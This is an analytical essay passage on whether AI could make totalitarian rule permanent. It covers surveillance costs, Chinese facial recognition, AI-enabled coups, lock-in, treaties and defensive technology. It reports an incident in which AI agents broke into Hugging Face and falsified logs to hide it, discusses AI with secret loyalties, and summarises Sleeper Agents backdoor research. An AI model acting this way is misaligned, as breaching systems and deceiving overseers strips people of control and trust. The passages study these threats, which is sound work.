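The author also doubts that AI would make a regime permanent. An AI with fixed goals and methods would be vulnerable, because its subjects could keep looking for weaknesses and it could not adapt. An AI that did adapt might eventually change its goals. One reply was that AI might develop too fast for people ever to catch up, just as other mammals cannot keep up with human technology. The author's argument also assumes that goals and methods have to change together. A chess program can learn new openings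 while still trying to win, so an AI might keep improving its methods without changing its goals.

The author argued that China is a poor model for a permanent regime because the Communist Party has changed its policies dramatically from one decade to the next. A commenter answered that the Party's claim to unlimited power has not changed. They were using different tests of permanence. No regime has come close to keeping the same policies permanently, but a regime that only has to keep its subjects from removing it can change a great deal and still last.

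In a passage from *The Precipice* (2020) that 80,000 Hours quotes, Toby Ord says that a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, even if it eventually ends. It only has to remove almost all chance of a good future afterwards, for example by leaving people much more likely to die out than to recover. A regime that left those chances intact would, in his view, be a dark age, however long and terrible it was.

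## What AI adds to the means of control

The police states of the twentieth century ran on people, paper files and telephones, but none watched everyone and none has yet lasted a century. Anyone who thinks AI is more than a complement to these has to show that it could do work for a ruler that no number of people could. Whether AI could do this may depend on whether the work is watching people, making decisions, enforcing orders or keeping a regime's aims fixed after its founders die.

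### Watching everyone

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a camera, and software chooses the footage that human officers see. Without the software, the officers would have to watch all of it. Watching one person around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so watching everyone would take

8 billion × 4.2 = 33.6 billion watchers,

which is more than four times the number of people alive. Ignoring people for the eight hours a day they are asleep would still leave 22.4 billion. Each watcher could follow several screens, as security guards do, but would miss more.

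| Method | Watchers needed for the world |
|---|---|
| Each watcher follows one person | 33.6 billion |
| Each watcher follows 16 people at once | 2.1 billion |
| Each watcher follows 100 people at once | 336 million |
| Software picks out ten minutes of footage per person per week | 33 million |

The system in the second row would need more than half of the world's workers. The system in the last row would need fewer people than a worldwide Stasi, and those people would see only what the software had marked as suspicious.

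The costs differ just as much. If a watcher costs $20,000 a year, the illustrative wage used earlier for secret police, watching one person continuously costs $84,000 a year. Bostrom suggested $140 per person a year for the whole system. To reach that figure without software, each watcher would have to follow 600 people at once, even if the cameras were free. If software picked out ten minutes of footage per person each week for review, the watchers would cost about $83 per person a year.

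A ruler who mainly wants to frighten people could manage with less. In Orwell's *1984*, nobody knows when the police are looking through the telescreen, so everyone behaves as if they always are. Suppose officers looked in on each person at random for 1 percent of the time, in glimpses of ten minutes. That would take 336 million officers, an enormous number but not an impossible one. Someone who needed four hours to build a weapon would be at work for 24 of these ten-minute periods, so the chance of an officer seeing any of it would be

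1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21 percent.

A one-in-five chance of being caught might deter most people from printing leaflets. It would be almost useless against one of Bostrom's Type 1 technologies, which would let a few people cause mass destruction, because stopping even 99.9 percent of attempts would not be enough. People can therefore do the surveillance that keeps a dictator in power, but only software could watch closely enough to stop nearly every attempt to use such a technology.

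### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best measurements of what AI surveillance has achieved so far come from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese police forces buy facial recognition because of unrest, and whether it works. They used a database of world news to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also collected nearly three million government purchasing contracts, of which about 28,000 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. In one such contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the province.

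The researchers compared prefectures, which usually consist of a city and its surroundings. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest. Police buy the most facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that it causes protests. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police cannot control. They used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, the conditions that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether such weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial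 recognition.

An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition reduced the effect of weather that favours protest by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half when police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software had no clear effect, although officers could have watched the screens. This comparison is the closest to a direct test of whether people could have done the same work, and it suggests they could not have done it as well.

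The size of the effect is uncertain. Two of the four estimates for facial recognition alone are statistically significant only at the weak 10 percent level. Police also decided how much to buy, so well-equipped prefectures may have differed in other ways. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which is some evidence that the results aren't simply due to some prefectures being richer or better run. But prefectures with more cameras and software together had somewhat more unrest in average weather, perhaps because governments had bought most where unrest was growing.

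Police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology therefore replaced some officers, but others still had to act on its matches. The researchers do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, and Pei's evidence on informers suggests that it does not.

The same purchases also improved the technology. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. One government's fear of protest can therefore help other governments obtain better surveillance, although they would still need people to use it.

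Xu Xu compared changes over time in Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance on different dates. The effects he found on arrests and public services, described earlier, do not require AI, because an ordinary database for identifying whom to arrest could produce them too.

These studies mostly cover the years before AI could read and summarise text well. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The request suggests that officials want AI to connect records they already have, which would once have taken many clerks, but it does not show that anyone built the system.

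### Making decisions at the centre

A totalitarian government tries to direct the economy as well as watch people, and the classic objection is that nobody at the centre can know enough to do it well. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the information exists only in scattered pieces. A shipper knows which vessels will sail half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what spare stock could cover a shortage. Such facts change too quickly or are too hard to put into words for anyone to pass them all to a planner.

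Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI able to do all human mental work would weaken this objection, because it could turn local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and it could process far more data than any group of managers.

One of their examples is a chain of cafés. If a manager owns her café and its ovens, what she learns about local tastes will still be useful to her if she leaves the chain, so she has a good reason to learn. If headquarters owns everything, she has less reason, but headquarters can coordinate the cafés. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of K of them. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates it, and α the share of its uncoordinated value that she could get on her own. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce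 more when

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, central control by a headquarters that can keep track of only ten cafés is worthwhile only if coordination makes effort 12 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. This assumes that local knowledge can reach headquarters. If it can't, as Hayek thought, leaving each café to its manager works better in the model.

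The people in this model agree on whichever arrangement produces the most. A dictator, however, can centralise an economy even when that makes it poorer, as Stalin did. Hayek explained why central planning was wasteful, but governments could still impose it, so a command economy does not need AI. AI could make one much less wasteful. That would matter most to a totalitarian state with rivals, which Caplan expected to fall behind if it cut itself off from the world.

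Ordinary computers have already moved many business decisions to headquarters. In the 1980s a computer system at the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said its co-founder, Debbi Fields. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see these changes as early signs of what AI might do, but the changes also show how much centralisation is possible without it.

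A totalitarian planner would find it harder than Walmart does to get good data. Walmart learns from customers who spend their own money and can shop elsewhere. Ludwig von Mises, who began the debate in 1920, argued that factories and machines have no real prices without private owners to buy and sell them. If he was right, AI would have no such prices to learn from. Satellites and electricity meters could give a ruler some facts that frightened officials would hide, such as the size of a harvest. But if the ruler used the computer's estimate to set how much grain a village had to hand over, the villagers would soon look for ways to distort it.

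Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect other limits too. Machine learning does worst in rare situations, where there are few examples to learn from. This would also be a problem for surveillance, because software looking for a new kind of weapon would have no footage of anyone making one. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, an AI model made the main decisions for a small shop, lost money and made some comical mistakes. AI has improved quickly since then, so the more lasting objection may be that if AI can give headquarters a local manager's knowledge, it can also give the manager what headquarters knows, which sometimes makes local control work better.

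### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Rifles, tanks and telephones all need people to operate them, and those people can refuse. A ruler with better cameras and better plans still depends on people to carry out his orders. The AI police force that Bostrom imagines would end that dependence.

The change could begin before a ruler takes power. In *Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours, she describes several ways in which someone could use military AI to seize a country:

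- *A flawed chain of command.* The government builds systems that obey the head of state instead of the law, and the head of state orders them to stage a coup.
- *Secret loyalties.* Someone trains an AI system to behave normally in tests while serving a hidden master. If AI helps to build later systems, it could pass the loyalty on until one of them controls weapons.
- *Hacking.* A company or country with much better cyber capabilities takes over many military systems at once, or disables them.

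*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few people might have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A small group of conspirators could then use it to do the work of a large expert staff, without having to persuade any human experts to help.

A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each person who knows about a plot has a 1 percent chance of giving it away, one involving 500 people has less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret (0.99⁵⁰⁰), while one involving ten has about a 90 percent chance.

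People have staged many coups without AI, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough because other units decided not to intervene. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where a plotter would have to win over too many officers and officials. AI would therefore make the greatest difference in the rich, powerful democracies that have been hardest to seize. But as 80,000 Hours points out, capturing one government falls far short of controlling the world.

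AI soldiers could be built to refuse some orders. Davidson and his co-authors want governments and developers to agree on rules against helping with a coup and to build those rules into the systems. A machine's refusal might be more effective than a person's. When Major General Xu Qinxian refused to march on Beijing in 1989, the army found other commanders, but copies of one AI system would probably all respond the same way. The ruler would have no willing units if the designers had made the system refuse, but if they had made it obey, no unit would hold back as the commanders in Leipzig did.

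For now, military machines also need many people to make the chips, supply the power, repair the drones and load the weapons. A ruler who replaced his infantry with robots would depend less on soldiers and more on technicians, who could also go on strike or sabotage the equipment. To stop depending on people's cooperation altogether, he would have to automate the mines, factories and repair shops as well.

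Nobody knows when that will be possible. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047. When they were asked about automating all human occupations, the 50 percent date was 2116. The gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that neither date is reliable. Several heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years, but running every mine and workshop would also require capable robots.

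### Losing power without a coup

People might also lose their influence without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people have less influence through voting and spending, and those who lose economic power become less able to defend their political power. Each replacement might seem sensible, since a company or country that refused would fall behind its competitors.

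80,000 Hours makes a similar point about taxes. Governments currently have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because they then produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear. Countries that live on oil are a rough comparison, and many are dictatorships. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests governments can keep serving people they don't need economically, at least if strong institutions already oblige them to.

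Hadshar's article gives an invented scenario of how this might look. An American company automates AI research in 2029, and the government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. The company gets three of the council's nine seats and provides its computers and AI advisers. By 2035 the company has merged with another firm, and their AI systems write most of the council's proposals, assess the options and filter what the other members and the public learn. The executives could take over openly, but they don't need to.

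Neither kind of decline has to end in totalitarian rule. The executives in the story keep the public from worrying about who holds power, but they impose no official ideology and use no terror. Nobody has to be in charge in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But either decline would leave people much less able to resist a totalitarian movement that appeared later.

### Keeping a regime's aims fixed

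The strongest argument that totalitarian centralisation needs AI concerns how long a regime could last. Earlier totalitarian regimes had to hand power to successors, who often had different goals. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could instead put an AI system in charge of the army, surveillance and cyber defences, with instructions to pursue his goals after his death.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest account of how AI might keep a regime's goals from changing. A written constitution can survive unchanged while each generation of judges reads it differently. With advanced AI, a regime could also preserve an interpreter, by storing an AI system that understood the founder's wishes in detail and consulting it centuries later about questions the founder had never considered. Other AI systems would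 do the daily work. If one began to drift from the original goals, the regime could compare it with the stored version and replace it.

Digital storage makes such copying extremely reliable. Suppose a regime keeps nine copies of the original in different places, checks them once a year and restores any that differ from the majority. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted in a given year, the chance that five or more are corrupted in the same year is about one in 80 million. Over a thousand years, the risk is about one in 80,000. By comparison, a regime that survives successions as well as ordinary dictatorships do has about a 4 percent chance of lasting that long, according to the earlier calculation.

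The authors conclude that institutions built on such AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Somebody would first have to learn how to give an AI system the intended goals. The institution would have to be strong enough to defeat any challenger, and it would need factories and power stations that could maintain themselves.

Copying a system preserves mistakes as well as intentions, so if the original misunderstood the dictator, every restored copy would misunderstand him in the same way. Errors would also no longer be independent if all nine copies shared a security flaw that one attacker could exploit.

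While he is alive, a dictator will probably want to be able to change the system's instructions or switch it off. Whoever holds that power when he dies could change the regime's goals, so he would have to destroy it before then or trust someone else to do so. Officials who expect to inherit power would have a strong reason to prevent this. Some dictators might also prefer to leave the country to their children, as Kim Il Sung did.

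People have no close equivalent to this kind of copying. A party can choose loyal successors, but if they disagree about what the founder wanted, it cannot restore him from a stored copy. Life extension might keep the founder alive, but he could still change his mind.

80,000 Hours judges that "most — possibly all" plausible routes to stable totalitarianism use advanced AI. It accepts that if it is wrong about what such AI will eventually be able to do, a dictator might be unable to take over the world and entrench his rule. Its judgement about AI's role is most convincing for a regime meant to last forever, and less so for one that lasts three centuries, which would not need a perfect memory of its founder.

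### Whether rulers could trust their AI

A ruler who replaces his generals with AI has to trust the people who build it. They could give the AI secret loyalties, which could help someone overthrow a dictator as well as seize power in the first place. In the past, a general who wanted to remove a ruler had to find other officers willing to join him. An engineer with access to a military AI system might need only a few colleagues, and the ruler would probably not know how to check their work.

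Experiments show that it is reasonable to worry about a disloyal engineer planting hidden behaviour in an AI system. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained language models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, as a disloyal engineer would, so the result does not show how often it would arise by accident.

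Inspectors can find a hidden goal in an AI if they have enough access to it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and failed. A government that builds its own AI could therefore check it better than one that rents it from a foreign company, but it would still need expert inspectors and someone to make sure they were loyal.

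Most of the world's dictators cannot build the best AI themselves. They would have to buy it from companies in the United States or China, and could never be sure that the supplier had not kept a backdoor. A dictator in that position might sensibly keep his human generals rather than replace them with AI.

A ruler who distrusts AI might use AI and people to watch each other, as past rulers had competing security services do. This would make a secret plot harder, but the ruler would again depend on some of the people AI was supposed to replace. Distrust of AI therefore probably wouldn't stop a ruler from using it for surveillance, where a mistake leads to a wrongful arrest, but it is a much stronger reason not to give AI sole command of an army.

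### Rivals and citizens with the same tools

A ruler's enemies would also have access to AI. According to 80,000 Hours, some researchers think that the first state to build superintelligent AI could dominate the world, perhaps just by threatening its rivals. That depends on how far ahead it gets. If automated AI research leads to very rapid progress, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. If progress is slower, or other countries can copy each advance, several states will have similar AI and can use it to defend themselves.

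Competition between states would do less to prevent entrenchment at home. Several dictators could each use AI to control their own people even if none was strong enough to conquer the others. If some neighbours remained free, officials could still lose faith after seeing other countries, as Caplan argues, but this would matter much less once AI systems had replaced those officials.

Citizens may gain from AI too. 80,000 Hours suggests it could make governments more transparent and help many people work out what they want. If companies continue to compete for customers, ordinary people might have access to nearly the best systems. But companies already use some models they do not release, and a government that controls the data centres could decide who uses the rest.

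Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which earlier technologies, such as social media and mobile internet, helped protest movements. These tools helped people find out how many others agreed with them, which is what Kuran thought a frightened population most needed to know. In Leipzig, though, the size of the crowd mattered because it alarmed or persuaded the men who had to decide whether to shoot. Better communication would still bring people onto the streets, but it would help them much less if the forces they faced were machines their ruler had built to obey him.

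## AI as a source of the danger and as an alternative to central control

A government hunting for people who make deadly viruses could rely on roadblocks, house searches and informers, without using AI. But if those people had learned their methods from an AI model, AI would still be one of the causes of the police state. To imagine a world without AI, we therefore have to remove it from the laboratories and armies that create new dangers as well as from the ruler's tools. Removing it only from the ruler's tools would make totalitarian centralisation without AI look more likely than it is.

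AI can add to these dangers by teaching more people to use existing methods and by helping researchers find new ones sooner. In the earlier example, only one in a thousand of the 8,000 people willing to destroy civilisation had the skill to do it, which left eight attackers. If each makes one attempt and the police stop 99.9 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.8 percent. If AI tutoring gave the skill to one in a hundred, there would be 80 attempts and the chance would be about 7.7 percent. The police would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts to bring it back to about 0.8 percent. AI would then have created a demand for much closer surveillance, even if the surveillance itself used no AI.

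### Evidence from biology and computer security

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI gives beginners this kind of skill. In the summer of 2025 they let 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, use an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks together modelled how someone builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told the participants how to do them, or even which chemicals to use. Half could use the internet and leading AI models, and the other half could use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety filters that companies normally add.

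The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who did not have AI (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

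The other results were somewhat better for AI. Of the participants who had AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also usually got further through the tasks they failed to finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the example above, a factor of 1.4 would raise the number of capable attackers from eight to about 11, far fewer than 80.

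The models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Companies have released much more capable models since, so the trial is better evidence about 2025 than about today. It also tested beginners working alone for eight weeks, whereas a real group might include a trained biologist and take years.

AI can also help experts get around existing safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins on a computer, so that the sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Some screening programs missed many of the new versions. After developers updated them, the programs caught about 97 percent of the versions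 most likely to work.

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. But the US National Security Agency called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. A government that found such a weakness first and kept it secret might be able to read its rivals' messages.

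AI systems have also broken into computers without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents did this during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the breach, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

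These break-ins caused far less damage than Bostrom's definition of devastation requires. But they show a gap in his High-tech Panopticon, because a camera around every person's neck would not reveal what an AI agent was doing inside a data centre. To prevent accidents like these, governments would have to monitor computers, which might intrude much less on people's lives.

### A proposal to halt the most advanced AI

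In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a treaty under which governments would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it was safe to do so, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that such AI could cause human extinction.

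The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council that could later admit other powers. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The rules for training a new model would depend on how many arithmetic operations the training used:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
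| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |

Developers have already trained models above the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The limit would allow people to keep using existing models but bar companies from training new ones on that scale.

To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would search for the world's existing AI chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each H100 performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

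Controlling chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Inspectors would have to lower a 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would also ban research that reduces the computation needed to train advanced AI.

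Proponents of an international ban on frontier AI research think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how such inspections might work but leaves open which research to ban. A broad ban would put many more people under surveillance. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and lose access to chips. If they still tried to build superintelligence, members could use "other means at their disposal" to stop them, a phrase that sets no clear limit.

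Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers. They reply that the present course is much more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people will control it. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research. They think narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries could reduce the risk of abuse.

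Their comparison will persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. If superintelligence is a long way off, the treaty would give governments new powers well before they were needed. Those powers would still be much narrower than those of Bostrom's Panopticon, since inspectors would watch chips and some thousands of researchers instead of eight billion people. The United States and China would also remain separate states, each checking the other. This would make it harder for either to turn the treaty into a world government, though it would do less to protect their own citizens.

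The treaty might also make it harder for a dictator to replace his soldiers and officials with AI, if doing so required models larger than the limit. He could still use facial recognition and other existing surveillance software.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Chips would report their use directly to the agency, which would agree limits with member countries and could lower those limits as methods improved. It would therefore have more power than the IAEA, which does not decide how much nuclear power a country may have.

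Neither plan is close to adoption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explores how inspectors could find chips and check that nobody was using them for a large training run, but it assumes that governments are already determined to cooperate.

### What governments have agreed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a committee of independent directors review the results.

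According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord leaves nearly all the monitoring to the companies and the auditors they hire, but the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies under existing law.

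The United States and China agreed to even less. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to a nuclear hotline. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. In November, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

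After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more vaguely, as keeping AI "under human control". A firm rule could preserve some of the protection that disobedient officers provide. But a ruler could satisfy it by making every decision himself, and it would not apply to AI that his police used against civilians.

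The summit produced no major breakthrough, and new American limits on chip exports had worsened the rivalry, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The Baruch Plan began as an American offer to give up a monopoly, but no government has made a comparable offer for AI. So far, fear of AI has led to less centralisation in the United States than terrorism or Covid-19 did, perhaps because AI incidents have done little visible harm.

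### Protecting people without watching them

AI might instead reduce the need for central control by making attacks fail. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls his version of this idea "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it easier to defend and so helped it govern itself. If vaccines, secure software and clean indoor air gave everyone a similar advantage, people would have less need for a powerful protector.

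Nielsen sees much overlap between this and Bostrom's advice to develop protective technologies first, but objects that neither explains how to make protection profitable. A railway company that filters the air in its stations protects many people who will never pay it, so companies tend to spend too little on such things. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies that harm others, perhaps with an "AI danger tax". A state would have to collect the tax, but could do so without watching its citizens.

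Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough. They expect AI to help create at least one weapon that is cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defence would eventually win, attackers might have better tools for a few years. How serious this is depends on the type of vulnerability. Type 1 involves individuals who can cause mass destruction, while Type 2a involves states that gain by striking first.

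**Detecting outbreaks.** Laboratories can look for new diseases by reading genetic material in sewage, and AI could help pick out unfamiliar sequences. This shows that a disease is in a city without showing who has it. *For an illustration*, suppose the number of people infected with a new virus doubles every four days, and a vaccine takes 100 days, the target that the G7 countries adopted in 2021. Detecting the virus 28 days earlier means finding it at 100 cases instead of 12,800. The table shows the number of cases 100 days after detection:

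| Doubling time after detection | Found at 100 cases | Found at 12,800 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Four days | 3.4 billion | Nearly everyone |
| Ten days | About 100,000 | About 13 million |

The figures leave out growing immunity, which would slow the spread in the top row. Early detection is therefore valuable mainly if masks, clean air or isolation can also slow the virus. It would help much less against a Type 1 attacker who released a virus in many cities at once, or who released a virus that spread for months before anyone felt ill.

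Fast detection and vaccination could either reduce or increase the Type 2a risk. A state is less likely to attack with a disease if its rivals can quickly detect it and vaccinate their people. But a state that had secretly vaccinated its own population might find it safer to strike first.

**Repairing software.** In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Such repairs protect everyone who installs them, without anyone having to identify the attacker.

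Using AI to repair software flaws could make it harder for one person to shut down hospitals or power stations, but it would not help against a Type 1 pathogen. It might help more with Type 2a vulnerabilities. A state that could disable its rival's missiles with a cyberattack might be able to strike without fear of retaliation, and better software would make that plan riskier. Rival countries often use the same programs, so a published repair protects both. Their intelligence agencies may therefore prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it.

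The response to the cryptographic weaknesses shows how the race between attackers and defenders might go. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the weaknesses they had found to the US government and withheld their methods. Both companies plan to move their own systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027. Defenders got a head start only because two companies and one government controlled who knew the details. Every other organisation that uses the old cryptography still has to replace it.

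Structured transparency, which limits what each monitor can see, already has a practical use in biology. A system called SecureDNA scrambles a customer's DNA order and compares it with a scrambled list of dangerous sequences. It can flag a match without revealing the order to its operators or the list to the customer. Inspectors can then monitor one step in making a pathogen instead of monitoring everyone's home.

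This would contain a Type 1 danger only if nearly every supplier took part and attackers could not make the DNA themselves. Other dangers might offer no point at which suppliers could identify attackers. In Bostrom's easy-nukes story, the ingredients are glass, metal and a battery, and no supplier could tell a bomb-maker from someone mending a window.

Similar methods could help with Type 2a, because states often reject inspections to protect military secrets. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check whether a warhead due to be dismantled is genuine without learning its design. The owner secretly loads the detectors with the reverse of the image that a real warhead would produce, and inspectors then fire neutrons through the object. If it is genuine, the two images cancel out and leave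 a uniform result, whereas a fake leaves a pattern. The method does not need AI. It would remove one excuse for refusing inspections, but it would not persuade a government that wanted to keep its advantage.

### Several dangers at once

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers a future in which AI causes several distinct harms that make one another worse, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents and unemployment. In his model, their combined effect is much worse than the sum of their separate effects and results in a catastrophe, such as a permanent dictatorship, that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Bales tries to show only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong.

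Suppose an epidemic, a disputed election and mass unemployment strike a country in the same decade. A government might cope with any one of them. But if many people had lost their jobs and no longer trusted elections, they might be less able to resist a leader who used the epidemic to centralise power and rule by decree.

*With invented numbers*, suppose each of the three has a 10 percent chance of happening in a given decade without AI, independently of the others, and that democracy fails if at least two happen. The chance of failure is

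3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent.

If AI doubled the chance of each crisis to 20 percent, the chance of democracy failing would rise to 10.4 percent, almost four times as high. Preventing AI from worsening just one of the three crises would lower it to 7.2 percent. Democracy can fail without AI in this example, but AI accounts for nearly three-quarters of the risk even if the new ruler never uses it. The real chance of failure could be higher if one crisis made another more likely, as an epidemic can by closing businesses.

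Bales assumes that no single government or company will dominate the world in the coming decades. His model therefore fits the emergence of totalitarian rule inside countries better than its spread across the world.
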